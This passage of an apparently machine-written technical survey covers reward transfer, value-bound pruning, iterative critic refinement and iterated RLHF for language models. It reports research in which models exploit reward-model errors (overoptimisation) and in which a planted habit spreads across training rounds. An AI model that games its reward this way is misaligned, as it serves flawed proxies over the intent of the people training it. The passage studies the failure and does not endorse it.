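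*One-Step Bellman Alignment Enables Provably Efficient Transfer in Online RL* tested retargeting in a grid world where the target task had random rewards and the old task had the same rewards plus random noise. Retargeting learned faster than ignoring the old task or pooling the old and new data without correction, both with a table of values and with a neural network. Pooling often did worse than ignoring the old task, which supports the warning about naive reuse. The results support the theory less strongly, because it predicts gains when the reward difference is simpler than the task, and independent noise in every cell isn't simple, though it may be small.

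### Bounds in place of estimates

A more cautious method uses old values only to rule out actions. Vora and Zhang (2025), in *Reward Adaptation Via Q-Manipulation*, assume that the target reward is a known function of several old rewards. They compute an upper and a lower bound on the best achievable value of each action, tighten the bounds step by step, and discard an action when its upper bound is below another action's lower bound.

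Suppose the target is correctness plus half of friendliness, and each quality has one lender. The table shows the best and worst scores achievable after each opening.

| Opening | Correctness | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Direct answer | 0 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.5 |

A direct answer can score at most 0.7 + 0.25 = 0.95. After a question, maximising correctness gives 1.0 for correctness and at least 0.2 for friendliness, a total of at least 1.2. The method can therefore safely discard the direct answer.

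Vora and Zhang prove that discarding actions in this way never removes the best policy if the initial bounds are correct. In small simulated tasks without randomness, the bounds often converged to the exact values before any learning. The published version, *Provably Efficient Reward Transfer in Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (Vora and Zhang, 2026), adds a proof that the method needs fewer samples, given an accurate "lite-model", a limited description of the environment.

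For text, that description is trivial, but there are far too many possible replies for the procedure. A baseline also supplies only a lower bound on the best achievable value, rather than the best and worst values themselves, because the best completion is at least as good as any the baseline writes. If its continuations average 0.2 after a question and 0.6 after a direct answer, and rewards run up to 1, the best achievable values lie between 0.2 and 1 and between 0.6 and 1. These ranges overlap, so the baseline's averages don't justify discarding the question. Under strong steering, a decoder that treats the averages as estimates rather than lower bounds discards it anyway.

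### Refreshing the critic on steered text

Liu and colleagues designed their main method, a four-step process called iterative value refinement, to correct critics trained only on text from the unsteered model.

1. Sample several replies to each prompt, four in the experiments, and score them with the target reward.
2. Train the critic to predict each reply's final reward from every point in it.
3. Steer the model with this critic and sample new replies.
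4. Score these replies, train the critic on them, and repeat.

In the tenant's case, the first critic assigns a question a value of 0.2, although the model steered at α = 0.1 would earn about 1 after starting with one. A critic trained on the steered replies would learn the higher value. Steering with this new critic would raise the chance of beginning a question from 2% to at least 95%, since direct answers are worth at most 0.7. But steering with the first critic makes questions rare, so only about 18 of every 1,000 new replies would contain one. Gentler steering during data collection would give the new critic more examples of questions.

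On multi-turn dialogue, a second round raised the average reward from about 2.8 to 3.1, and a third raised it only to 3.15. On summaries, the second round added 0.05. GPT-4 preferred the steered dialogue to the original model's in 77.5% of comparisons. The researchers estimate that training took half as much computation as DPO, but eight times as much as two earlier critics that skip these steps. *Q♯* provides theoretical support for a related method, which trains a critic on newly generated data. It proves that this method converges to the best policy for the penalised problem, provided that the critic can represent the correct values.

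Refreshing a critic corrects value estimates that were based on the wrong model finishing the reply. It can't recover replies that the model almost never writes, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't correct errors in the target reward, and a more accurate critic may be more effective at steering the model toward replies that exploit those errors. The experiments measured rewards, overall preferences and safety, so they don't show what happened to habits such as flattery.

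### Restarting from the reference model

A borrower can also start from an earlier model instead of the baseline. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this choice in training in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, they collected new preferences on the latest model's replies, trained a new reward model and trained the language model again. A reward model with 7 billion parameters was used in place of human judgement, while the language model had only 410 million.

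Restarting each round from the pre-alignment model was the most reliable option, especially when the reward model was trained on all the preferences collected so far. Continuing from the latest model worked badly. After it exploited the reward model's errors in the second round, its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even with a new reward model. Starting from a mixture of old and new weights improved the average result but didn't fix the most badly damaged runs.

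These results support using the reference model as the prior when the baseline has heavily exploited its old reward. The support is indirect because the results come from small models and from training. Restarting also discards useful behaviour the baseline learned, and each round requires new preferences and another training run. Some exploitation of the reward model remained after four rounds under every setup the researchers tried.

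A restart can't remove a flaw that the starting model already has. Hahm and colleagues ran five rounds of a similar procedure, always restarting from the model with the planted habit. The word "AI" spread rapidly to nearly all replies in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. By then, both replies in many of the new comparisons contained the word, so those comparisons no longer taught the reward model to prefer it. But quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round, because most of the model's better replies still contained the word.
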